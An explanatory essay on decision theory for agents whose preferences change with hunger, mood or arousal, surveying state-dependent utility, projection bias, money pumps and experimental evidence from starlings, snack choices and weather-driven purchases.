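# Coherence and exploitability of agents whose preferences shift with internal state

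## What does it mean for preferences to depend on an internal state?

People and other animals want different things when hungry, frightened or aroused than when fed and calm. An internal state is a condition of the agent itself, such as hunger, mood or arousal, that affects what it chooses. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and values, was developed around agents with stable values, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to agents whose values change with their internal state. Such an agent may trade one thing for another and later trade back, sometimes paying both times. Whether that is a fault in its reasoning, and whether anyone else can profit from it, depends a good deal on whether the internal state changes how much the agent will get out of an outcome or how it ranks that outcome before receiving it.

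### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, while many economists identify it with the pattern of choices itself. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

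Under uncertainty, the size of the utilities starts to matter. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year aboard has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. If there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, the expected utility of going is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100, so Thoma should go. According to expected utility theory, rational preferences rank options by this probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

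The numbers come from choices between lotteries, an idea of Frank Ramsey's that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. Putting home at 100 on the boat scale means being indifferent between staying home and a lottery with a 4/9 chance of the good year aboard and a 5/9 chance of the bad one, since 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100. Lotteries determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers, so doubling every number and adding seven would not change any choice. For the same reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, comparing two people's utilities requires a further assumption. Presumably, so does comparing one person's utilities in two moods.

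Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the expected utility pattern exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that yields B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that yields A with that same probability and otherwise C.
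- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

All four axioms constrain a single ranking. None of them links the ranking an agent holds at noon to the one it holds at midnight, so an agent can satisfy every axiom at every moment and still reverse its preferences every hour. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) emphasizes this point, comparing a person at two times to two people with different tastes, neither of whom is irrational for disagreeing with the other. That seems correct as a reading of the economists' definition of rationality. But the definition applies to one choice at a time, so it leaves open whether a series of choices, each fine by itself, can add up to something the agent would have paid to avoid.

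### Three ways for a preference to change with a mood

"My preferences changed with my mood" is ambiguous, and the meanings behave very differently once trading starts.

Sometimes an outcome's value depends on the state the agent is in when it receives the outcome, which we call dependence on the state at payoff. Soup, for example, is worth more to someone who is cold when they eat it. We can write this value as U(x, s), where x is the prize and s is the state at payoff. The notation goes back to work on what economists call state-dependent utility, where a prize's value depends on which state of the world occurs. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) assigns a utility to each pair of prize and state, so the same prize can have different utilities in different states. Its examples include insurance on life, health and heirlooms, and a football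 fan who must choose between the stadium and the television without knowing whether it will rain. It makes little difference to the formalism that hunger is internal and rain is external, because the agent is also unsure today how hungry it will be tomorrow.

Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that insurance economists routinely let utility depend on health without particular trouble, though this dependence makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets.

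In other cases, preferences depend on the state at choice, meaning that the agent ranks the same fully described outcomes differently depending on its state when it chooses. A single utility function of prize and state cannot represent these preferences. They require a family of functions, U_s(x), one for each state s at the moment of choice. For example, the agent may rank A above B when calm and B above A when anxious.

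That definition depends on outcomes being "fully described." Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description is incomplete if adding some circumstance to the outcome would make the agent like it more or less. By this rule, "soup tomorrow" is incomplete, and "soup tomorrow, eaten while the agent is cold" is better. So the x in U_s(x) already contains the agent's state at payoff. The state at choice matters only if the agent values this more fully described outcome differently in different moods.

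Outcomes can be described too finely. If "A, chosen while anxious" and "A, chosen while calm" count as different outcomes, then a change in preference between the two moods is never a reversal, because the choices concern different things. Thoma discusses how the same move can make circular preferences disappear, along with a remedy from the philosopher John Broome, who adds requirements of rational indifference, under which an agent should not care about certain differences in description. The agent's mood when buying a ticket seems like a reasonable candidate for such a difference, at least when the ticket is otherwise identical. But that is a substantive claim about rationality that does not follow from the four axioms.

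The remaining possibility is that the agent cares about how it will feel when the payoff arrives but predicts this wrongly. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change, so their forecast falls somewhere between their present and future tastes.

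### Asking today about tomorrow

A simple test distinguishes dependence on the state at payoff from dependence on the state at choice. One can ask the agent today about an outcome that arrives tomorrow, once when it is calm and once when it is anxious, and check whether the two answers agree.

Suppose we ask an agent to choose something for tomorrow, once when it is calm and once when it is anxious. If only its state at payoff matters, the two answers should match, because both choices are for the same person in whatever state that person will be in tomorrow. If its state at choice matters, the answers can differ. The test needs to hold fixed what the agent believes about tomorrow. Anxiety today is evidence of anxiety tomorrow, so even an agent that cares only about its state at payoff may sensibly change its answer.

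Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen ran something close to this test in 1998, as Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, either in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or right after lunch. Some were hungry when they chose, and others had just eaten. Among the hungry workers, 78% of those choosing for the late afternoon picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those choosing for after lunch. That gap fits dependence on the state at payoff. But among workers choosing for after lunch, 42% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Both groups were choosing the same kind of snack for the same time of day, which suggests that their preferences also depended on their state when they chose.

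Today's hunger therefore affected the choice, which it should not have done if only the state at payoff counted. Loewenstein and colleagues explain this by saying that hungry people overestimate how hungry they will be next week. The percentages fit that explanation, but they would equally fit people who predict next week's appetite perfectly and, while hungry, want their later selves to have the chocolate. Telling the two explanations apart would require correcting the forecast. Once it has an accurate forecast of its later tastes, an agent that mispredicted should agree with its later self, whereas an agent whose ranking depends on its state at choice would still disagree.

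The term "state-dependent" is used in two senses. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of controlling random processes, uses it for preferences that depend on the state at the time of choice, while Karni and Schmeidler use it in the other sense. The paper also notes that preferences that change with the date, such as an impatience that grows as a reward comes near, are a special case. If the date is treated as one component of the state, the same theory applies in the class of problems the paper covers. This is why the large literature on impatience is also relevant to hunger and mood.

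### A ticket for A or B

The distinction is easiest to follow in a small example of trade. An agent holds a ticket for prize A or for prize B. It can swap one for the other while trading is open, and the ticket pays out only after all trading has ended. The agent's values depend on its state at choice:

| State when choosing | Ticket for A | Ticket for B |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 6 |
| Anxious | 6 | 10 |

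Money adds to these values one for one, so the agent will pay up to 4 to turn a ticket for B into a ticket for A when calm, and up to 4 for the reverse when anxious. Money also allows values to be compared across moods, which lottery choices cannot do. This comparison assumes that a unit of cash is worth the same to the agent in both states, which may well be false for real anxious people.

The delay before payout matters because the agent gets nothing from holding a ticket in the meantime. Its outcome depends only on which ticket it holds at the end and how much cash it has left. If the agent were using the prize from minute to minute, a fee for swapping would buy something, just as someone who rents a coat in the cold and returns it in the sun gets warmth for the rental fee.

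Now suppose instead that the same four numbers describe how much the agent will enjoy each prize given its state on the day of payout. Let p be the probability that it will be anxious that day. The ticket for A is worth 10(1 − p) + 6p, or 10 − 4p, and the ticket for B is worth 6 + 4p. The agent should hold A if p is below one half and B if p is above it, whatever its mood during trading. It may still swap, and even pay to swap, when it learns something that moves p across one half. This is an ordinary response to new information, which expected utility theory can easily accommodate.

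### Plans, pumps and losses

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later still prefers to carry out the plan it preferred earlier, unless it has learned something relevant. The ticket holder is not dynamically consistent, because it plans to keep A until payout while it is calm but wants to get rid of A once it becomes anxious, even though it has learned nothing new about either prize.

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. An outcome is dominated if another available outcome is better by every ranking the agent holds during the episode.

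That last definition is stricter than it may look, because a change of mind does not count as a loss in itself. Suppose the agent starts with A, swaps it for B at no charge while anxious, and keeps B to the end. By the calm ranking it has gone from 10 to 6, and by the anxious ranking from 6 to 10. The outcome may be regrettable, but it is not dominated. Suppose instead that the agent trades back to A and has paid 2 in fees along the way. It ends with 8 rather than 10 by the calm ranking and 4 rather than 6 by the anxious one, so the round trip is a loss by both.

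The standard victim of a money pump has intransitive preferences that never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. Alex pays a dollar at each trade and ends up with the original computer and 97 of an original hundred dollars. The ticket holder's preferences change with mood, but they are not cyclic in either mood, and both rankings could satisfy all four axioms. An argument that Alex's preferences are irrational therefore does not automatically apply to the ticket holder's, even if both lose the same amount of money.

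### Why the subject matters

For economists, state-dependent preferences matter in practice for insurance, saving and shopping. How much insurance people should buy against illness depends on what money will be worth to them when they are ill, so the relevant state is the one at payoff. Different problems arise when people make plans in one state and abandon them in another. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a stressed student who starts smoking, intending to quit at graduation, but is addicted by then and carries on.

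Philosophers have mostly asked which of a person's changing values should guide a choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety in return for an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but will probably hate it then, so considering his state at the time of the trip seems to settle the case in favour of keeping the £50. Pettigrew's case of Fernando is harder. Fernando can bind himself today to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, which he now favours, knowing that once retired he will want the money to go to his children. Even if he predicts correctly how everything will feel, his younger and older selves rank the same donation differently, and it is not clear why either ranking should decide. In a case from Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, the choice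 itself determines the later preference, because if you marry you will prefer being unmarried, and if you stay single you will prefer being married.

People who study AI come to the subject through coherence arguments, which are arguments that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk dominated outcomes. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* offers reasons of this kind for thinking about sufficiently advanced AI in terms of probability and expected utility by default, before anyone has seen such a system. If these arguments also cover agents whose preferences shift with an internal state, a very capable system should tend to behave as though it had one fixed utility function. Otherwise, they give much less ground for predicting what a system with something like moods would do.

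## Do hunger, mood and arousal change what people and animals choose?

Hunger changes what people and animals choose, and sexual arousal changes at least what people say they would choose. In most experiments the reward follows the choice almost at once, so it is hard to tell whether the choice depends on the state at the time of choosing or the state at the time of payoff. A hungry animal that picks the larger meal, for example, will still be hungry when it eats, so its behaviour fits both explanations equally well. Choices made now for a later time can separate the two, and most of the useful evidence of that sort comes from people. The animal experiments are still useful because they show how easily an observer who overlooks hunger can mistake sensible behaviour for incoherence.

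### Starlings and decoys

Adding a second, worse chicken dish to a menu often changes the choice of people who prefer fish to chicken, though it should not. Biologists have reported similar effects in animals, and some took them as evidence that animals, like people, value an option by comparing it with the others available.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, proposed that changes in hunger can make animals' choices look irrational. People can be told what their options are, but animals have to learn about them by eating over many trials. Adding a poor option, or decoy, to the training changes how much an animal eats, and so how hungry it is when tested. Its preferences can be expected to change with its hunger. Their example is a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream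 to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a cycle, but they don't show that her preferences are intransitive, because her state changed between choices.

An experiment tested the idea on European starlings. The birds chose between a large portion of food after a long delay and a small portion after a short one. Both gave half a unit of food per second of delay. Two decoys, one large and slow and one small and quick, gave only a quarter of a unit per second. A 60-second pause also separated feeding opportunities, so large portions gave more food per second of total waiting time than small ones. A bird therefore ate more overall while training with the large decoy than with the small one.

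In one experiment without decoys, the experimenters gave the birds extra food to mimic the difference in intake, and the birds favoured the large portion more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.008). In another, six birds trained with the decoys, and the experimenters did not correct their intake. Their preferences shifted in the same direction, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). For six other birds, the experimenters made up the difference in food, and any shift was too small to detect (p = 0.68).

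They also compared choices from two options with choices from three. When the two menus came from different training regimes, the birds with uncorrected intake chose the small portion more often if a third option, the decoy, was present (p = 0.049). This should not happen if the birds' ranking of the options is stable. The effect did not appear when both menus came from the same regime, so that intake was equal and only the presence of the decoy differed.

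The samples are small, and a test with six birds could easily miss a moderate effect of the decoy itself. The strongest evidence comes from the experiment without decoys, where a difference in food was enough to shift the birds' preference. Hunger changed how strongly they preferred the large portion, but they still preferred it overall. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every such anomaly in animals.

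Differences in internal state may explain two well-known effects of context on animals' choices. In an experiment on grey jays, one group spent 25 trials choosing between one raisin and three, while another chose between one raisin and one. Both groups were then offered one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube or three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay presumably feels less safe. The group that had seen only single raisins took the riskier option more often, but it may have been hungrier, since those jays had collected about 25 raisins each and the others about 62. Similarly, hummingbirds that visited a poor third type of flower probably took in less energy, and their preference shifted towards the richer of the other two types. Both explanations are plausible, but they remain conjectures because neither study measured the birds' state.

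A larger portion may matter more to a hungrier bird. Suppose that an animal's fitness, meaning its chances of surviving and breeding, grows with the square root of its energy reserves, and that it can add either 5 units or 3. With reserves of 4, the large portion brings fitness to 3 and the small one to about 2.65, a gap of 0.35. With reserves of 20, the results are 5 and about 4.80, a gap of 0.20. The large portion is better both times, but the hungry animal loses more fitness by choosing the small one. If animals make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the hungrier starlings should choose the large portion more consistently, as they did. However, the better-fed birds also took longer to start pecking, so they may simply have paid less attention.

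Theoretical biologists, including John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, have built models in which an optimal forager's choices look intransitive to an observer who ignores its energy reserves. The animal has one stable utility function U(x, s) of food x and reserves s, but the observer leaves out s. The starling results are consistent with this kind of model, in which preferences depend on the animal's state when it receives the food. They don't rule out preferences that depend on its state when it chooses, because the food arrived so soon after the peck that the two states were nearly the same.

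The direction of the effect is less predictable than the square-root example suggests. Other experimenters have found that hunger makes animals more impulsive, so they favour small, quick rewards. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that the best response to low reserves depends on details such as how long the animal must wait between meals and how risky the options are.

### Food first met when hungry

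Stable preferences over food and reserves do not explain the result of a second line of starling research. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2005) trained starlings on two sources of identical food, one that the birds met only when hungry and one that they met only after being fed. Earlier work had found that starlings trained this way prefer the source they met when hungry, whether or not they are hungry when tested.

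Pompilio and Kacelnik tested how much longer the birds would wait for food from a source they associated with hunger. That source delivered food after 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment, while the source associated with being fed always took 10 seconds. The birds strongly preferred the "hungry" source when the delays were equal. Their preference weakened as that source's delay grew, and they became indifferent only at 17.5 seconds, a 75% longer wait for the same food. They had not confused the delays. Locusts show a similar preference, so it does not seem to require a sophisticated brain.

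The starlings' preference depended on how much the food had benefited them when they first learned about its source. Neither the state at choice nor the state at payoff explains the preference, because it was the same in both states. Of the three meanings, a mistaken forecast comes closest, if the remembered value counts as a prediction of what the food will be worth now. That reading is a stretch, because the birds knew the delays well. Either way, these starlings could have done better by ignoring the history, unlike an animal that eats more eagerly because it is hungry.

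### Next week's snack

The snack choices described earlier do separate hunger at choice from hunger at payoff. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, collected them from four groups of 50 employees at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. None of the employees knew they were in an experiment. They thought someone was giving away free snacks.

| Hunger when choosing | Snack for late afternoon (hungry) | Snack for after lunch (full) |
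|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% unhealthy | 42% unhealthy |
| Full | 56% unhealthy | 26% unhealthy |

Averaged over the table, expecting to be hungry next week raised the share of people choosing crisps, nuts or chocolate over fruit by about 33 percentage points, and being hungry now raised it by 19. Both effects were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. (One of the paper's tables implies 44% rather than 42% for one group, which doesn't affect the argument.) Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, which is a weakness of the design.

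The largest effect in the study appeared when the researchers came back a week later with the snacks and let everyone choose again. About half of the 200 participants had asked for an unhealthy snack in advance, but more than four in five took one when it was in front of them. Almost nobody switched from chocolate to fruit, but among people who had planned on fruit, 82% of those who were now hungry changed their minds, as did well over half of those who had just eaten.

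Hunger cannot explain most of that switching, because people who were hungry both times switched, and so did people who were full both times. The usual explanation is impatience. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, fruit yields 25 units of benefit at first and 200 later, while chocolate yields 100 each time. If people count any benefit that isn't immediate at half its value, they prefer chocolate when choosing on the spot, by 150 to 125. When they choose a period in advance, all the benefits are halved, so they prefer fruit, by 112.5 to 100. The ranking changes as the snack approaches, even though the outcomes and the person's hunger stay the same. The preference therefore depends on the state at the time of choice, and the relevant part of that state is the date.

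Read and van Leeuwen doubt that their participants mispredicted anything here, because a hungry person choosing for an afternoon when they would also be hungry could tell from their current appetite what they would want. The participants seem to have wanted their later selves to show more restraint than they were willing to show in the present.

### Projection bias

The effect of present hunger is different, and here a mistaken forecast is the leading explanation. Loewenstein and colleagues turned their idea of projection bias into a formula. If a person is now in state s′ and will be in state s when the outcome x arrives, the value they predict is

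predicted U(x, s) = (1 − α) × U(x, s) + α × U(x, s′),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the forecast is accurate. At α = 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 2 to someone who is full, while an apple is worth 5 either way. A hungry person choosing a snack for after lunch, when they will be full, should pick the apple. But with α = 0.5, they predict that the chocolate will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so they pick the chocolate. With α = 0.3, they would predict 4.4 and choose correctly. The bias changes the decision only when α is above 0.375, so a moderate bias is more likely to cause a mistake when the options are close in value.

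Projection bias can produce broken plans even in an agent whose values, properly described, never change. The utility function U(x, s) is stable throughout and is the same one that describes the well-behaved starling, but the agent puts partly the wrong state into it.

The snack choices alone cannot show that people mispredict, so some experimenters have asked people for forecasts. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The experimenters then rewarded each group for guessing the other's price accurately. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Both guesses were wrong in the direction of the guessers' own price, by a little under half the gap between the two prices. These participants were predicting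 other people's prices, but in a related study people also underestimated how much they themselves would ask for a mug once they owned it.

Serious illness may be closer to hunger than owning a mug is, since it changes the person. People waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year ahead. Those who received a kidney had expected to be better off than they later reported being, and those who did not had expected to be worse off. Both groups underestimated how far they would adapt. People can usually at least predict the direction of a change, and Loewenstein and colleagues know of only one possible exception. People expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it.

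We can crudely estimate the strength of the bias, α, by treating the snack percentages as a rough measure of appetite and the choices of the groups whose hunger matched as correct. The hungry workers' choices for after lunch then imply an α of about 0.3, the full workers' choices for the late afternoon about 0.4, and the mug guesses about 0.45. There is no reason to expect α to be the same for everything. As Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge, a single α would mean that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine is equally bad at imagining thirst and addiction.

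### Hot and cold states

Loewenstein's broader account covers what he calls visceral states, such as hunger, fear, pain and sexual arousal, which come and go quickly but strongly motivate people while they last. A person in a "cold", unaroused state has trouble imagining being in a "hot" one, and vice versa. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the quiz had made them curious.

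The best-known experiment on arousal, Ariely and Loewenstein's *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), is harder to interpret. Male college students were assigned to answer questions either in a neutral state or while sexually aroused by self-stimulation. The questions covered how appealing they found various activities, whether they would do morally questionable things to obtain sex, and whether they would have unsafe sex when aroused. Ariely and Loewenstein report that arousal strongly affected all three kinds of answers, and conclude that people cannot predict how arousal will influence them.

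On unsafe sex, both groups described what they would do when aroused, so a difference between their answers cannot come from different states at the time of the outcome. Ariely and Loewenstein read it as a bad forecast by the students in the neutral state, but the aroused students may also have ranked the same risks differently because of their arousal. All the decisions were hypothetical, so nobody knows which group more accurately described what its members would do.

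Later studies support the finding, though the effect may be smaller than first reported. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, used sexually explicit videos and imagined romantic scenarios, with videos meant to cause anger or amusement for comparison. Arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original experiment. Crosby et al. (2021) cite later studies in which aroused people were less inclined to use condoms. They also describe a replication of a blackjack experiment in which men had taken more risks than women, especially after seeing attractive faces. The replication again found riskier play when people were aroused, but no difference between men and women. The basic effect therefore looks reasonably reliable for stated intentions, but the findings about who shows it do not.

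Winning at blackjack does nothing to satisfy sexual desire. When a state changes unrelated choices, it is less natural to explain the change by saying that a payoff's value depends on the chooser's state when the payoff arrives. Hunger also has effects of this kind. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you’re hungry* describes an experiment that compared people who had fasted for ten hours with people who had eaten within the previous two. Both groups answered questions such as whether they would rather have five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours, with delays of up to a year.

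The hungry participants were more impatient for food, which makes sense because food next month won't relieve hunger now. They were also more impatient for non-food rewards, though this effect was about a quarter as large. Those rewards wouldn't relieve their hunger, which would pass whichever one they chose, so this effect looks more like a change in how they ranked outcomes when choosing, although hungry people may also misjudge how much they will want the later reward.

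### Coats, convertibles and air conditioners

Laboratory choices usually have low stakes, and people might be more careful when spending real money. The best field evidence uses the weather, which affects an internal state by making people feel cold. Most people buy a winter coat to wear for more than one day, so how cold they feel on the day they buy it should have little effect on their choice.

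In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied about two million orders of cold-weather items and found that a 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. Projection bias would explain this, because someone with the bias who orders a coat on a cold day overestimates how much they will want it later, and may return it once the weather warms. Buyers who predict the coat's usefulness correctly should be no more likely to return it if they order on a cold day, and if anything less likely, since cold days tend to come together and the coat will be useful when it arrives.

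That is a small effect for a large change in temperature, though it comes from ordinary customers spending their own money. The researchers fitted the projection bias formula to the orders and estimated α at about one half, near the top of the range from the snack and mug studies. Other explanations remain possible. Cold days may attract less committed buyers, who are more likely to change their minds, or shoppers may correctly predict how they will feel in the cold but wrongly expect a colder winter.

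Cars are a harder test than coats because they cost far more and last for years. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), by Busse and colleagues, found that purchases of convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles depend heavily on the weather at the time. None of the rational explanations they considered could account for the whole effect. Projection bias could, but so could salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out at the moment, such as a convertible's open roof on a sunny day.

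The same ambiguity is clearer in *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables* (Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2024), which used search and sales records from an online retailer. On hot days people bought more air conditioners, and on hot, windy days they bought fewer clothes dryers. The weather had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness does not depend on it, so heat did not simply increase shopping in general. But people shopping for an air conditioner in hot weather also searched less intensively and bought less energy-efficient models. Projection bias does not obviously predict this, because a buyer who overestimates how often they will run an air conditioner should care more about its running costs, and these buyers seem to have cared less. Bonan and colleagues think that models of memory and attention can explain the pattern. If so, the problem for at least some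 of these shoppers was less that they forecast their later comfort wrongly than that they gave it little thought.

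## Can expected utility theory accept a utility that depends on the state?

A hungry starling and a shopper who feels cold can both have stable values if we write those values as U(x, s), a function of the prize x and the state s in which the agent receives it. The best-known version of expected utility theory, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, rules out such functions. Savage wanted to infer an agent's beliefs from its bets, so he needed a prize to be worth the same in every state. Without this requirement, the agent still maximizes an expected utility and avoids Dutch books, but we can no longer infer from its bets how likely it thinks each state is.

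### How Savage gets probabilities from bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in a lottery as given, whereas Savage started with neither probabilities nor utilities. *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory* (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022) describes Savage's theory in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state settles everything the agent is unsure about, a consequence is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The agent ranks the acts, and the theorist has only that ranking to work with.

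Suppose an agent prefers $100 to nothing, and would rather win the $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads. Savage infers that the agent thinks rain is more likely than heads. With enough events to compare, including very unlikely ones, preferences between such bets fix a numerical probability for every event. The theorist can then treat acts as lotteries with known chances and find the utilities by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

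The inference about rain only works if $100 is as good on a wet day as on a dry one. Two of Savage's postulates are meant to guarantee this:

- P3: if the agent prefers x for sure to y for sure, it also prefers x to y given any event that matters to its choices.
- P4: if the agent would rather bet on one event than on another for some pair of prizes, it would do so for every pair, as long as winning is better than losing.

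P3 is easy to violate. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention someone walking in a park who prefers carrying an umbrella if it rains and not carrying one if it is sunny.

P4 can fail even if more money is always better. In their main example, a person buying life insurance values x dollars at x if they live and at √x if they die. Let F be an event with probability 1/20 in which they live, and G an event with probability 1/3 in which they die. A $100 bet on F has an expected utility of 100/20 = 5, and the same bet on G has an expected utility of √100/3, or about 3.3, so the person bets on F. With a $25 prize, the expected utilities are 1.25 for F and about 1.7 for G, so the person bets on G. Savage would have to conclude that F is both more and less likely than G.

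This person isn't obviously irrational. Baccelli argues that P4 must hold for the measurement to work, but that someone can violate it and still have sensible beliefs and desires.

### A husband bets on his wife's operation

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) illustrates the problem with a man who loves his wife. She needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be "somehow worthless" to him if she died. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. Aumann concluded that nothing in this situation counts as a consequence in Savage's sense, because nothing in it has a value independent of the state.

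Baccelli calls the husband Mr. Smith and describes four ways he might react to his wife's death. In each case, x dollars have a utility of x for him if she lives.

| Mr. Smith, if she dies | Value of x dollars | Postulate violated | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more cautious | √x | P4 | Large and small bets give conflicting rankings of events |
| Renounces worldly goods | −x | P3 | Her death seems less likely than an impossible event |
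| No longer cares about anything | Constant | None | Her death gets probability 0 |
| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | None | Her death gets probability 1/3 |

In the last two rows, Mr. Smith actually thinks his wife has an even chance. His bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method still gets his beliefs wrong. Offering him more bets of the same kind would not help, because his choices would all fit the same wrong beliefs.

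Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences badly. Mr. Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed" rather than just "$50", and this need not be worth the same as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". That description seems reasonable, but Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every act, including every way of assigning these longer consequences to states. With prizes of $0 and $50 and two possible results of the operation, there are four consequences and sixteen acts, and only four of the acts are possible. The other twelve give Mr. Smith something like "$50 and the operation has succeeded" after the operation has failed. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) quotes Aumann's own example of such an act: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

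Schipper thinks the problem is general. If we describe states fully enough to say what every available action would lead to, the set of all acts must contain incoherent ones. These always include the acts that give the same consequence in every state, which is a problem for P3 because it is about exactly those acts. A theorist could keep only the coherent acts, but would then have fewer choices from which to infer the agent's beliefs. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020) similarly worry in *States and Contingencies* that states detailed enough to resolve all uncertainty can make preferences unobservable. They propose coarser "contingencies", so that the agent's choices are observable at least in principle.

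### Only the product matters

Instead of redescribing the consequences, we can let the utility vary. The value of an act f is then

V(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s), s),

where the sum runs over the states, p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(f(s), s) is the value in that state of the prize that f gives there. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that when the prizes are money and more is always better, this amounts to Savage's system without P4. So expected utility theory can accept a utility that depends on the state.

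However, p and u appear only multiplied together. For any other probabilities q that give every state a positive chance, we can define v(x, s) as p(s) × u(x, s) / q(s). Then q(s) × v(x, s) equals p(s) × u(x, s) for every prize and state, so q and v give every act the same value as p and u do.

For example, suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be ill or healthy next month, and a dollar is worth 2 to it when ill and 1 when healthy. If we halve the value of a dollar when ill and double the probability of illness, the "probabilities" become 1 and 1/2, which we can rescale to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they sum to one. We now have an agent that thinks illness is twice as likely as health and values a dollar equally in both states. It would always make the same choices as the original agent.

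Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could assign the same beliefs to every agent that satisfies Savage's postulates, say a uniform probability over all the states, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utility. We can't even tell which states an agent considers impossible, because an agent that doesn't care what it receives in some state may instead be like the Mr. Smith who no longer cares about anything. Utility is less ambiguous in the states that affect the agent's choices. Within each of those, every combination of probabilities and utilities that fits the agent's behaviour gives the same ranking of prizes, the same ranking of gaps in utility and the same degree of risk aversion.

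Textbooks say that Savage's probabilities are unique, which is true if utility is assumed not to depend on the state. In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane use an example about currencies to show how little this settles. The exchange rate between dollars and yen is different in each of three states. An agent values dollars in proportion to their amount, and doesn't care which of the three states it wins a dollar in.

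| State | Yen per dollar | Probability inferred from dollar bets | Probability inferred from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

A theorist who pays out in dollars will infer that the states are equally likely. A yen buys 1/100 of a dollar in the first state, 1/125 in the second and 1/150 in the third, so the agent would rather win a yen in the first state. A theorist who pays out in yen, and assumes that a yen is worth the same in every state, will therefore infer probabilities proportional to those fractions, as shown in the last column. Both sets of bets satisfy Savage's postulates, so each theorist can claim to have found the agent's unique probabilities.

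Offering both currencies together doesn't help. The agent would prefer 110 yen to a dollar in the first state and a dollar to 110 yen in the other two, which violates P3, so Savage's theorem no longer applies. The agent's choices don't show whether dollars or yen have the constant value, and quite possibly neither does.

### A Dutch book against someone who expects to be ill?

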